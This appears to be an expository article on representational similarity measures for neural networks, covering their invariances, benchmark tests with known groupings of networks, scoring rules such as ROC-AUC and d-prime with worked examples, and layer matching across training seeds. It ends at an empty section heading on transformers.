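# Testing whether similarity measures tell apart neural networks that differ in architecture, training data or random seed

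## Similarity measures and the need for a known answer

A representational similarity measure takes the internal activations of two artificial neural networks on the same inputs and returns one number for how similar they are. A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a sequence of layers made up of units, each of which outputs a number called its activation. Researchers compare activations as well as final answers because two networks can reach the same answers through different internal computations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues named three questions such a number could help settle in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019): whether networks with the same architecture (the arrangement of layers and units) learn similar things from different random starting weights, whether layers of different architectures correspond, and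 how much the training dataset matters.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines 53 similarity measures, some for internal activations and some for outputs, and warns that two measures can give materially different results on the same pair of networks. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) adds a group built on diffusion geometry and describes the performance of similarity measures in general as "very task-dependent". *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence from neuroscience that the choice of measure can change which networks appear to match the brain best.

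Researchers cannot settle such a disagreement by looking up the true similarity of two networks. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), whose benchmark *ReSi* runs 24 measures through six tests, explain that no general ground truth covers all the ways networks can differ, such as in accuracy, robustness, reliance on texture or shape, and training data. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) add in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that, without an outside standard, researchers can judge a measure only against other measures, its own stability, or disturbances that someone has argued are important. This is why researchers are interested in networks whose differences are known in advance.

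### Representations as matrices

A network's representation is the matrix $X$ of one layer's activations on a fixed set of $N$ probe inputs. It has $N$ rows, one per input, and $p$ columns, one per unit in the layer. A second network run on the same inputs gives a matrix $Y$ with $N$ rows and $q$ columns, where $q$ can differ from $p$.

Activations sometimes have to be converted into one row per input. Image networks often produce a grid of activations for each picture, which researchers flatten into one long row or average over positions. Language networks produce one vector per token (a word or piece of a word). For BERT, a widely used language network, the ReSi tests either keep the vector that feeds the final classifier or average the vectors for all tokens.

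Comparing two such matrices column by column does not work, as three toy networks with two units each show:

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (3, 4) |
| 2 | (0, 5) | (5, 0) | (−4, 3) |
| 3 | (−5, 0) | (0, −5) | (−3, −4) |
| 4 | (0, −5) | (−5, 0) | (4, −3) |

Network B is network A with its two units listed in the opposite order. Across the four inputs, unit 1 of A and unit 1 of B have a correlation of exactly 0, so a unit-by-unit comparison would suggest that the networks are unrelated. Network C is A after a rotation of about 53 degrees. Its first unit correlates with A's first unit at 0.6, and no reordering of units turns C back into A. Yet the inputs have the same arrangement in all three networks, because the distance between each pair of inputs is the same. For example, inputs 1 and 2 are always 7.07 apart, and inputs 1 and 3 are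 always 10 apart.

A measure's value therefore has to stay the same under some changes to a representation, which are called the measure's invariances. Four kinds of change matter here. A permutation reorders the units. A rotation replaces $X$ by $XQ$ with $Q^\top Q = I$ (strictly, this is an orthogonal transformation, which can also be a reflection or a reordering). Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. An invertible linear map replaces $X$ by $XA$ for any invertible matrix $A$. Such maps include the other three kinds of change and can also stretch some directions far more than others.

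Almost everyone agrees that a similarity measure should ignore permutations of units, since their numbering is arbitrary, but researchers disagree about whether it should also ignore invertible linear maps. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer computes a function of $XW$, where $W$ holds its weights, so replacing $X$ by $XA$ and $W$ by $A^{-1}W$ leaves the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues accept this but object that training is sensitive to such maps. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and networks with different starting weights end up with similar high-variance directions. The relative size of directions thus carries information, which a measure loses if it ignores all invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues therefore want measures to be invariant only to rotation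 and uniform scaling.

### The measures

The formulas below assume centred columns, with each unit's mean over the inputs subtracted. $X_i$ is row $i$, the activations on one input, and $x_j$ is column $j$, the activations of one unit. $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed, and it has become a common default:

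$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

It compares how the two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every unit of $X$ and every unit of $Y$. Multiplying the dot product of each pair of inputs in $X$ by the dot product of the same pair in $Y$, then summing over all pairs, gives the same number. The score runs from 0 to 1.

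Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for linear combinations of units that correlate across the two networks. It finds the combination of $X$'s units and the combination of $Y$'s units with the highest possible correlation $\rho_1$, then the best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With $p \le q$, the score is the mean:

$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

CCA and CKA disagree in a simple case. If we multiply the second unit of network A by ten and compare the result with the original A, CCA gives 1, because the scaling is an invertible linear map, while linear CKA gives 0.71. Both calculations are correct. The results differ because the two formulas define similarity differently.

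Two variants of CCA try to make it less sensitive to noise. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) first reduces each representation to its main directions of variance, usually enough of them to account for 99 per cent, and then computes the mean canonical correlation on what remains. PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more of $X$:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|$$

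Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th combination of $X$'s units. The weights come from $X$ alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after one representation has been rotated onto the other as well as possible:

$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F=\left(\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*\right)^{1/2}$$

The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The distance between networks A and C is 0. Like any distance, it becomes a similarity measure when its sign is reversed. Many researchers first scale both matrices to norm 1. The ReSi benchmark includes the distance with and without this scaling as two separate measures, and they perform quite differently.

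Linear predictivity allows any linear map in place of a rotation. It measures how well the units of one network can be predicted from the units of the other:

$$R^2(X,Y)=1-\frac{\min_B\|X-YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

In this form $Y$ predicts $X$, and the opposite direction generally gives another value.

Soft matching is much stricter. It pairs units with units and permits no rotation:

$$d_{\mathrm{SM}}(X,Y)=\Big(\min_P\sum_{k,l}P_{kl}\,\|x_k-y_l\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

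The matrix $P$ has no negative entries, and its rows each sum to $1/p$ and its columns to $1/q$, so a unit's match can be split across several units when the networks differ in width. When the widths are equal, the best $P$ is a one-to-one pairing. The matched units correlate perfectly between networks A and B, but their mean correlation is only 0.6 between A and C, even though the arrangement of inputs is the same.

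In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) use modified forms of Procrustes, linear predictivity and soft matching. They fit the map on four fifths of the inputs, apply it to the remaining fifth, and report the average correlation between each mapped unit and its counterpart, repeating this until every fifth has served as the test set. Testing on held-out inputs keeps a flexible map from scoring higher because of chance fits. The modified measures also have slightly different invariances, since rotating the target network changes which units enter the average.

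Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience, where researchers needed to compare recordings with no common units at all. For each network, it builds a table of dissimilarities between all pairs of inputs, and then it correlates the two tables:

$$D^X_{ij}=1-\mathrm{corr}(X_i,X_j),\qquad \mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(D^X_{ij},\,D^Y_{ij}\big)_{i<j}$$

With 1,000 inputs, the second correlation runs over 499,500 pairs. RSA leaves open which measure is used to build the tables and which is used to compare them. Wu and colleagues use Pearson correlation for both, while the ReSi benchmark uses Pearson to build the tables and Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order, to compare them.

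The Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbours drops most of the geometry and keeps only who is close to whom. For each input $i$, let $\mathcal N_X(i)$ be the set of its $k$ nearest inputs in $X$:

$$J(X,Y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal N_X(i)\cap\mathcal N_Y(i)|}{|\mathcal N_X(i)\cup\mathcal N_Y(i)|}$$

The ReSi benchmark sets $k=10$ and finds neighbours by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. An input that keeps five of its ten neighbours contributes 5/15, or 0.33, rather than 0.5, because the two neighbour sets together contain 15 distinct inputs.

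GULP (the acronym comes from "unified linear probing") approaches the matter through use. Suppose someone trains one ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights) on $X$ and another on $Y$, both for the same target. GULP measures how far their predictions could differ in the worst case. Write $C_X=X^\top X/N$, $C_Y=Y^\top Y/N$, $C_{XY}=X^\top Y/N$, $K_X=(C_X+\lambda I)^{-1}$ and $K_Y=(C_Y+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Then

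$$\mathrm{GULP}_\lambda=\Big(\mathrm{tr}(K_XC_XK_XC_X)+\mathrm{tr}(K_YC_YK_YC_Y)-2\,\mathrm{tr}(K_XC_{XY}K_YC_{XY}^\top)\Big)^{1/2}$$

When $\lambda=0$ and no unit is redundant, the squared GULP distance reduces to $p+q-2\sum_i\rho_i^2$, where the $\rho_i$ are the canonical correlations. The ReSi benchmark runs GULP at $\lambda=0$, so its GULP results are for a measure related to CCA.

The next table lists the invariances of each measure. "Yes" means that applying the change to either network leaves the score as it was.

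| Measure | Permutation | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CCA (mean correlation) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | only if the retained directions stay the same |
| PWCCA | yes | only for $Y$ | yes | only for $Y$ |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | yes | yes | only after scaling to norm 1 | no |
| RSA with Pearson dissimilarities | yes | no | yes | no |
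| Linear predictivity ($R^2$) | yes | yes | yes | only for $Y$, the predictor |
| Soft matching | yes | no | only after scaling to norm 1 | no |
| Nearest-neighbour Jaccard (cosine) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| GULP | yes | yes | yes, after normalisation | only at $\lambda=0$ |

Two entries differ from what other papers report. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists PWCCA as sensitive to permutation, but PWCCA's weights sum over all units of $X$, so the order of the units has no effect. Wu and colleagues describe RSA as invariant to rotation, which is true when the tables contain Euclidean distances, as Khaous and Wisniewski point out. It is not true for Pearson correlation, which first subtracts the mean across units from each row, because a rotation changes that mean.

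### Two ways to supply a known answer

The table lists the differences that each measure ignores, which is all that theory can establish. Researchers need experiments to find out whether the differences a measure does detect are ones that anyone cares about, and those experiments require pairs of networks for which the right answer is known from another source. ReSi distinguishes two such sources, grounding by prediction and grounding by design.

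Grounding by prediction uses the networks' behaviour as the known answer. If two networks differ in accuracy or make different predictions on individual inputs, a good measure should rate their representations as less alike. In the ReSi version, ten networks differ only in the training seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. The test checks whether ranking the 45 pairs of networks by representational similarity agrees with ranking them by difference in behaviour. It doesn't require knowing where a difference in behaviour came from, but this is also a weakness, because the difference may lie almost entirely in the final classifier rather than in the representation.

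If two networks produce different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classifier explains the whole difference. But two networks can also behave identically while having quite dissimilar representations, as the 2023 survey stresses. A test that grades similarity measures against outputs would penalize a measure for reporting a real internal difference between two such networks.

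Only a few fields can offer something better, an outside description of how the inputs should be arranged. Khaous and Wisniewski found one in speech, where the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract place a language's vowels on a plane. Phoneticians can measure these positions without using any of the networks being compared. With RSA as the measure, the median score against this reference over fifteen languages is 0.90 for trained speech and audio networks, 0.85 for plain spectral features, 0.50 for untrained networks, and 0.33 for a network trained on images. These scores provide a scale for interpreting a value such as 0.87.

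Grounding by design takes the construction of the networks as the answer. Researchers build or collect groups of networks, so that members of a group share a recipe and different groups do not, and ask whether the measure recovers the groups. Three designed differences carry most of this work:

- Architecture. Wu and colleagues collected 35 vision networks, all trained on the same ImageNet-1k photographs, and sorted them into families such as convolutional networks and transformers. Their families also depend on whether training used labels, so architecture is not the only thing that varies.
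- Training data. In one ReSi test, a group of five networks learns from correct labels, another five learn from fully random labels, and further groups can fall in between.
- Training seed. Networks that differ only in the seed are repeated runs of one recipe. Kornblith and colleagues used such runs to ask whether a measure matches each layer of one network with the layer at the same depth in another.

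The seed also provides a baseline in the tests of training data. Networks within a ReSi group differ by seed (and in one test also by randomly drawn training features), so pairs within the group show how much two networks differ when they are meant to be trained the same way. Networks from groups with different training data should differ by more than that.

What the designer claims is relational. If $R$ and $R'$ are representations from the same group and $R^*$ comes from a different group, then a similarity measure $m$ should satisfy

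$$m(R,R^*)<m(R,R')$$

Two groups of five networks give 20 within-group pairs and 25 between-group pairs, and various scores can summarise how well a similarity measure separates the two sets of pairs.

Because the inequality only compares scores with each other, it can be tested without interpreting their absolute values, which is difficult. The 2023 survey notes that a cosine similarity of 0.95 sounds nearly identical but corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, and that the Procrustes distance between two random representations grows with their width. There is no general way to tell whether a CKA of 0.8 is high, or which Procrustes distance would match it. A measure that gives 0.97 within groups and 0.95 between them satisfies the inequality, while one that gives 0.60 and 0.70 does not. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the result as long as it preserves their order, so the same test can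 be used for a correlation, a distance and a neighbour count.

If two architectures differ in width, a score that drifts with width will shift differently for between-group and within-group pairs, and this alone can still change their order. The inequality also assumes that networks grouped by design are also grouped by their internal representations, which *Measuring the Measures* (2025), a comparison of measures across model families, calls a human intuition.

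## How separation is turned into a score

A test with known groups produces a table with one similarity value for every pair of networks. Ten networks give 45 values, and usually only some of the within-group pairs score higher than the between-group pairs. Researchers need a rule to turn the table into one number. Several are in use, and they can lead to different conclusions from the same table.

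A small invented example shows how they differ. A measure compares three networks from family F and three from family G:

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | – | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| F2 | 0.92 | – | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| F3 | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| G1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | – | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| G2 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | – | 0.66 |
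| G3 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.66 | – |

There are six within-family pairs and nine between-family pairs. Every F network is more similar to the other F networks than to any G network, but every G network is also more similar to every F network than to the other G networks. The measure therefore recovers family F perfectly but does not recover family G at all. This could happen if G's training recipe produces much more varied networks than F's.

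### Counting correct comparisons

Kornblith and colleagues used matching accuracy to compare layers in networks that differ only in their seed. For each layer $l$ of one network, they look for the most similar layer in a second network with the same architecture, and count a success if it is the layer at the same depth:

$$\mathrm{MA}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb 1\Big[\arg\max_k\, m\big(X^{(l)},Y^{(k)}\big)=l\Big]$$

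Here $L$ is the number of layers, and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over pairs of networks. Guessing gives $1/L$, or 10 per cent for ten layers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also applies the score within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. One method often fails even this test. It trains a connection between two layers and judges their similarity by how well the joined network does its task.

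We can apply the same idea to families by checking whether each network's most similar partner belongs to its own family. All three F networks pass. Each G network is most similar to an F network, with a similarity of 0.78, so all three fail and the accuracy is 50 per cent. Guessing would give 40 per cent, because two of the five possible partners are in the right family. The accuracy depends only on the highest value in each row.

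The conformity rate uses more of the table. It is the share of cases in which the inequality $m(R,R^*)<m(R,R')$ holds, where $R$ and $R'$ come from one group and $R^*$ from another:

$$\mathrm{Conf}=\frac{\#\{(R,R',R^*):\ m(R,R^*)<m(R,R')\}}{\#\{(R,R',R^*)\}}$$

In the example, each of the six networks can serve as $R$, with two choices of $R'$ and three of $R^*$, giving 36 comparisons. The 18 that start from an F network are all correct and the 18 that start from a G network are all wrong, so the conformity rate is 50 per cent. A measure that returned random numbers would also get 50 per cent on average.

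ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, drops the requirement that the two pairs share a network. It is the probability that a randomly chosen within-group pair scores higher than a randomly chosen between-group pair. Let $\mathcal W$ be the set of within-group pairs, $\mathcal B$ the set of between-group pairs, and $s_i$ the similarity of pair $i$. Ties count as half in the formula that Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give for classifiers in *Performance metrics in machine learning*:

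$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal W||\mathcal B|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal W}\sum_{j\in\mathcal B}\Big(\mathbb 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb 1[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

The three F pairs each score higher than all nine between-family pairs, and the three G pairs score higher than none of them, so the ROC-AUC is 27/54, or 0.50. This is the chance level, although the measure's scores are clearly not random.

Conformity and ROC-AUC agree here, but they can differ when there are more families. Suppose there are three families of three networks. Pairs within the first and third families score 0.9, pairs within the second score 0.5, pairs between the first and third score 0.6, and all other pairs score 0.3. Every network is more similar to its own family than to any other, so conformity is 100 per cent. ROC-AUC is only 0.89, because it also compares the second family's 0.5 with the 0.6 between the other two families.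 It reaches 1 only if every within-family pair scores higher than every between-family pair.

Pooling all pairs also gives large families more weight. The 35 vision networks in *Measuring the Measures* include a family of 14 convolutional networks trained with labels, while the other five families have four or five members each. The large family supplies 91 of the 125 within-family pairs, so a ROC-AUC over all pairs depends mostly on the similarity scores among those 14 networks.

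### Precision, recall and the chance level

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) starts from the same ranking of pairs but gives the top of the ranking more weight. We sort the pairs from most to least similar and move down the list. Precision is the share of the pairs so far that are within-group, and recall is the share of all within-group pairs found so far. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) defines average precision (AP) as the area under the curve of precision against recall. For a finite list, the usual calculation is the mean precision at the ranks $r_i$ where the within-group pairs appear:

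$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal W|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal W}\mathrm{precision}(r_i)$$

The F pairs occupy ranks 1 to 3, each with a precision of 1. Nine between-family pairs occupy ranks 4 to 12, and the G pairs occupy ranks 13, 14 and 15, with precisions of 4/13, 5/14 and 6/15. The average of the six precisions is 0.68, which looks much better than a ROC-AUC of 0.50.

The chance level of AUPRC depends on the share of within-group pairs among all pairs, whereas the chance level of ROC-AUC is 0.5 for any share. In a random ranking, the expected precision at any point equals that share, so average precision is close to it. *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on finding smooth transitions between film shots, checks this by simulation and gets an average precision of 0.20 for 10,000 random scores with 20 per cent positives.

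In smaller samples the chance level is a little higher, because the precision at a within-group pair always counts that pair itself as a hit. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025) derive the exact expectation in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, assuming that all orders are equally likely. For $m$ within-group pairs among $N$ pairs, with the whole list counted, their formula becomes

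$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{AP}]=\frac{(m-1)N+(N-m)H_N}{N(N-1)},\qquad H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$$

For the worked example it gives 0.50, against a within-family share of 0.40, so 0.68 is a modest gain over chance. For groups of five networks the values are:

| Groups of five | All pairs | Within-group pairs | Share within | Expected AP of a random ranking | Lowest possible AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
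| 2 | 45 | 20 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 105 | 30 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 300 | 50 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

An AUPRC of 0.45 is no better than guessing with two groups but far above chance with five. This matters for the ReSi benchmark because the number of groups varies between its tests. Klabunde and colleagues train up to five groups for a test but keep only two or three whose accuracies differ clearly. For BERT on SST2, a dataset of movie-review sentences, the tests with random labels and with artificial shortcuts (clues added to the inputs that can give away the label) use three groups. The test with altered training sentences uses two, so the same AUPRC is less impressive there.

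Klabunde and colleagues added AUPRC because the ratio of between-group to within-group pairs can bias the conformity rate. AUPRC does not remove this problem, because its chance level also depends on that ratio.

### Comparing averages

Other scores use the sizes of the similarity values as well as their order. D-prime, which comes from signal detection theory, divides the difference between the mean within-group and between-group similarities by their typical spread:

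$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\mathcal W}-\mu_{\mathcal B}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(\sigma_{\mathcal W}^2+\sigma_{\mathcal B}^2\big)}}$$

In the example the means are 0.79 and 0.76 and the standard deviations are 0.111 and 0.016, so $d'$ is 0.38. (Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ in the variances gives 0.34.)

How the pairs are pooled matters far more. *Measuring the Measures* computes d-prime in both directions between two families and reports the average. If this means using the within-family pairs of one family at a time, F gets 8.57 and G gets −4.90, for an average of 1.84. That is close to 2, which the paper cites as the conventional threshold for strong discrimination, whereas pooling both families' pairs from the same table gives almost no separation. The results differ because pooling counts the gap between F's and G's internal similarity as spread, and the family-by-family calculation does not. Reporting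 only the average also hides G's large negative score.

The contrastive ratio, which Wu and colleagues use alongside d-prime, ignores spread:

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\mu_{\mathcal W}-\mu_{\mathcal B}}{\mu_{\mathcal W}+\mu_{\mathcal B}}$$

Here the ratio is 0.03/1.55, or 0.019. It depends on where the measure's zero lies. Mapping every similarity $s$ to $(1+s)/2$, a common way of moving correlations onto a scale from 0 to 1, lowers the ratio to 0.008 but leaves d-prime unchanged.

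The silhouette score gives each network its own value. For network $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the rest of its family and $b(i)$ its average distance to the other family. Then

$$\mathrm{sil}(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),b(i)\}}$$

and the overall score is the mean over networks. Taking $1-s$ as the distance, F1 has $a=0.09$ and $b=0.24$, which gives 0.63. The other F networks get 0.58 and 0.54, while the G networks get −0.23, −0.25 and −0.27. The mean is 0.17, but the individual values show immediately which family the measure misses.

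### Layers in order

Layers within a network have an order, so a test can require more than two groups of pairs. Klabunde and colleagues expect similarity to fall as layers get further apart. For layers $i\le j<k\le l$, the outer pair should not be more similar than the inner pair:

$$m\big(R^{(i)},R^{(l)}\big)\le m\big(R^{(j)},R^{(k)}\big)$$

They report how often this holds and the Spearman rank correlation between similarity and the distance $j-i$ over all pairs of layers with $i<j$. A good measure gives a negative correlation, so they reverse the sign to make higher scores better.

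These two scores can disagree as well. Suppose a network has four layers, with similarities of 0.95 between layers 1 and 2, 0.80 between 2 and 3, 0.60 between 3 and 4, 0.75 between 1 and 3, 0.55 between 2 and 4, and 0.50 between 1 and 4. In all nine comparisons of an outer pair with an inner pair, the inner pair is more similar, as it should be. Yet the Spearman score is only 0.77, partly because layers 3 and 4 are neighbours but less similar than layers 1 and 3. The network changes more in its later layers, and the correlation penalises the measure for this even though the measure is not at fault. The nested comparisons allow for such uneven change.

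The two-family example has no layers, but we can give within-family pairs a distance of 0 and between-family pairs a distance of 1. Both sets have an average rank of 8, so the Spearman correlation is 0.

### What happens when a measure is rescaled

Many measures come in several versions that rank all pairs identically but use different scales. For example, we could treat the similarities in the table as cosines, convert each to its angle $\theta$ in degrees, and use $1-\theta/90$ as the new similarity without changing the ranking.

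| Score | Original similarities | Converted to angles | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching accuracy | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Conformity rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Spearman correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D-prime (all pairs pooled) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Silhouette | 0.17 | 0.11 | about 0 |
| Contrastive ratio | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0 |

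Converting similarities to angles raises d-prime and lowers silhouette, even though the measure contains the same information. The conversion stretches the scale near 1, where the F pairs lie. D-prime rises because the within-family mean increases relative to the between-family mean. Silhouette falls because the distances inside F grow relative to those between the families. For example, a similarity of 0.92 is a third as far from 1 as a similarity of 0.76, but the corresponding angles are 23 and 41 degrees, so the smaller is more than half the larger.

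Once both representations have norm 1, two of ReSi's 24 measures express the same quantity on different scales. Orthogonal Procrustes distance equals $\sqrt{2-2c}$ and the orthogonal angular shape metric equals $\arccos c$, where $c$ is the nuclear norm of $X^\top Y$. Each is an increasing function of the other, and Klabunde and colleagues report identical results for the two because ReSi's scores depend only on rank. D-prime would generally differ between them, so a small lead in d-prime for one measure over another may come from the choice of scale.

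Rank-based scores are stable in this way, but they ignore margins. A measure that gives similarities of 0.97 within groups and 0.96 between them gets a ROC-AUC of 1, and so does one that gives 0.97 and 0.10. When several measures reach 1 in an easy test, ROC-AUC and AUPRC cannot rank those measures against each other.

### Pairs that share a network

All these scores count pairs of networks, but the pairs are not independent, because each network appears in several of them. Two groups of five networks give 45 pairs, and each network appears in nine, so one unusual training run shifts nine values together. Suppose a measure separates the two groups perfectly, except that one network has a similarity of 0.1 to every other network. Its four within-group pairs drop to the bottom of the ranking, and ROC-AUC falls from 1.00 to 0.82. Counting pairs makes this look like four separate failures, although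 one network caused them all.

Standard confidence intervals and p-values assume independent observations, so they overstate how much evidence 45 pairs of the same ten networks provide. This affects the ReSi tests that correlate similarity with differences in behaviour. The results for graph networks probably mark too many correlations as significant. Most measures there reach significance at the 5 per cent level from a correlation of about 0.29, the standard threshold for 45 independent observations. PWCCA and linear regression, whose values depend on the direction of comparison, reach it from about 0.21, the threshold for 90.

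A permutation test avoids the problem if it shuffles the group labels among the networks and keeps the table of 45 values intact. Shuffling the values themselves would break up the dependence between pairs that share a network. We recompute the score for each assignment of labels. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the true one, that score at least as high as the true groups.

The worked example is small enough to do this completely, because six networks can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. The true split has the highest average precision and the highest pooled d-prime of the ten, so the p-value for either score is 0.10, the lowest possible with so few networks. For ROC-AUC, five of the ten splits do at least as well as the true one, so the p-value is 0.50. Two groups of five allow 126 splits and a smallest p-value of about 0.008, while three groups of five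 allow 126,126 splits. Even a very low p-value shows only that the labels carry some information about the similarities, and a single family whose networks are very similar to each other can be enough to produce one.

Confidence intervals also need resampling by network, because each network is used in many comparisons and the scores are therefore dependent. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) studies the same problem in face recognition, where one photograph is used in many comparisons. In its simulation of two equally accurate algorithms on 50 people with five images each, intervals that ignore this dependence can make one algorithm look worse than the other. Two resampling methods common in face recognition can also produce this false difference. The subsets bootstrap redraws people together with all their comparisons, and the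 two-level bootstrap also redraws individual scores.

Two other methods did better when error rates were not close to zero. The vertex bootstrap redraws the items and rebuilds the table from them. An item drawn twice would be compared with itself, so the method fills that cell with a randomly chosen comparison from the original data. The double-or-nothing bootstrap gives each item a random weight of zero or two and weights each pair by the product of its two items' weights. For error rates near zero, Fogliato and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions, with a variance adjusted for the dependence between comparisons.

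In a similarity test, the networks correspond to the photographs and the groups to the people. Redrawing whole groups makes little sense when there are only two or three, so it is better to redraw networks within each group. The interval then describes how much the score would vary across new training runs of the same recipes, but not what score other recipes would give. With five networks per group, the interval is still rough, because the theoretical guarantees for these bootstraps hold for large samples. A simpler check is to leave out one network at a time and recompute the score. In the example with a single odd network, removing that network returns ROC-AUC to 1.00.

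## Matching layers across networks that differ only in their seed

The test whose correct answer is least open to dispute compares networks that have the same architecture and training procedure and differ only in their seed. The fourth layer of one network should be more similar to the fourth layer of another than to the second or seventh layer of that other network. Kornblith and colleagues proposed this as a sanity check and scored it by matching accuracy, the share of layers whose most similar layer in another network is the one at the same depth.

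### Convolutional networks

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of Tiny-10, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Tiny-10 has eight convolutional layers, a layer that averages over image positions, and an output layer. The comparison left out the output layer, so each layer had nine possible matches in another network, and guessing would succeed 11.1 per cent of the time. Matching every layer of each network to a layer in each of the other nine networks takes 810 choices.

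Linear CKA found the corresponding layer in 99.3 per cent of the 810 cases. Linear regression ($R^2$ summed over both directions) reached 45.4 per cent, and PWCCA reached 11.1 per cent. CCA and SVCCA each have two results, one from averaging the canonical correlations and one from averaging their squares. CCA scored 1.4 and 10.6 per cent respectively, and SVCCA scored 9.9 and 15.1 per cent. Kornblith and colleagues also varied the share of variance that SVCCA retains, but no setting revealed the layer structure.

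A score near 11 per cent can arise without random matching. If the same layer of the second network were the most similar to every layer of the first, exactly one match in nine would be right. CCA's 1.4 per cent is far below the rate expected from guessing, so its errors must be systematic.

CKA's success also depends on its normalisation. The numerator alone reaches 22.2 per cent, because a layer with large activations can then score highly with almost any other layer. RBF CKA replaces the dot product of two inputs with $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between them, so a small $\sigma$ gives more influence to close neighbours. It reaches 99.3 per cent when $\sigma$ is 0.8 times the median distance between inputs and 99.1 per cent at 0.4 times, but only 80.6 per cent at 0.2 times.

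The differences between CCA, linear regression and CKA become easier to understand when we write all three in terms of principal directions. Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th principal direction of $X$, as a unit vector over the inputs, and let $\lambda_i$ be proportional to the variance along it. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for $Y$. Then

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,\qquad R^2_{\mathrm{LR}}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

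CCA with squared correlations gives every direction the same weight. Linear regression weights the directions of one network by their variance, and CKA weights the directions of both networks this way. Matching accuracy is 10.6 per cent for CCA, 45.4 per cent for linear regression and 99.3 per cent for CKA, which supports the view that the high-variance directions are the ones that repeated runs share.

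PWCCA also weights the directions of one network, but less steeply. Kornblith and colleagues prove that squaring the correlations and dot products in PWCCA's formula turns it into linear regression. Without the squares, low-variance directions keep much more influence, which may be why PWCCA matched far fewer layers.

They also compared Tiny-10 with ResNet-14, a network with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Only CKA showed a meaningful correspondence between the layers. However, two different architectures have no agreed pairs of corresponding layers, so they judged this by eye from the similarity plots and could not compute an accuracy.

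### Transformers

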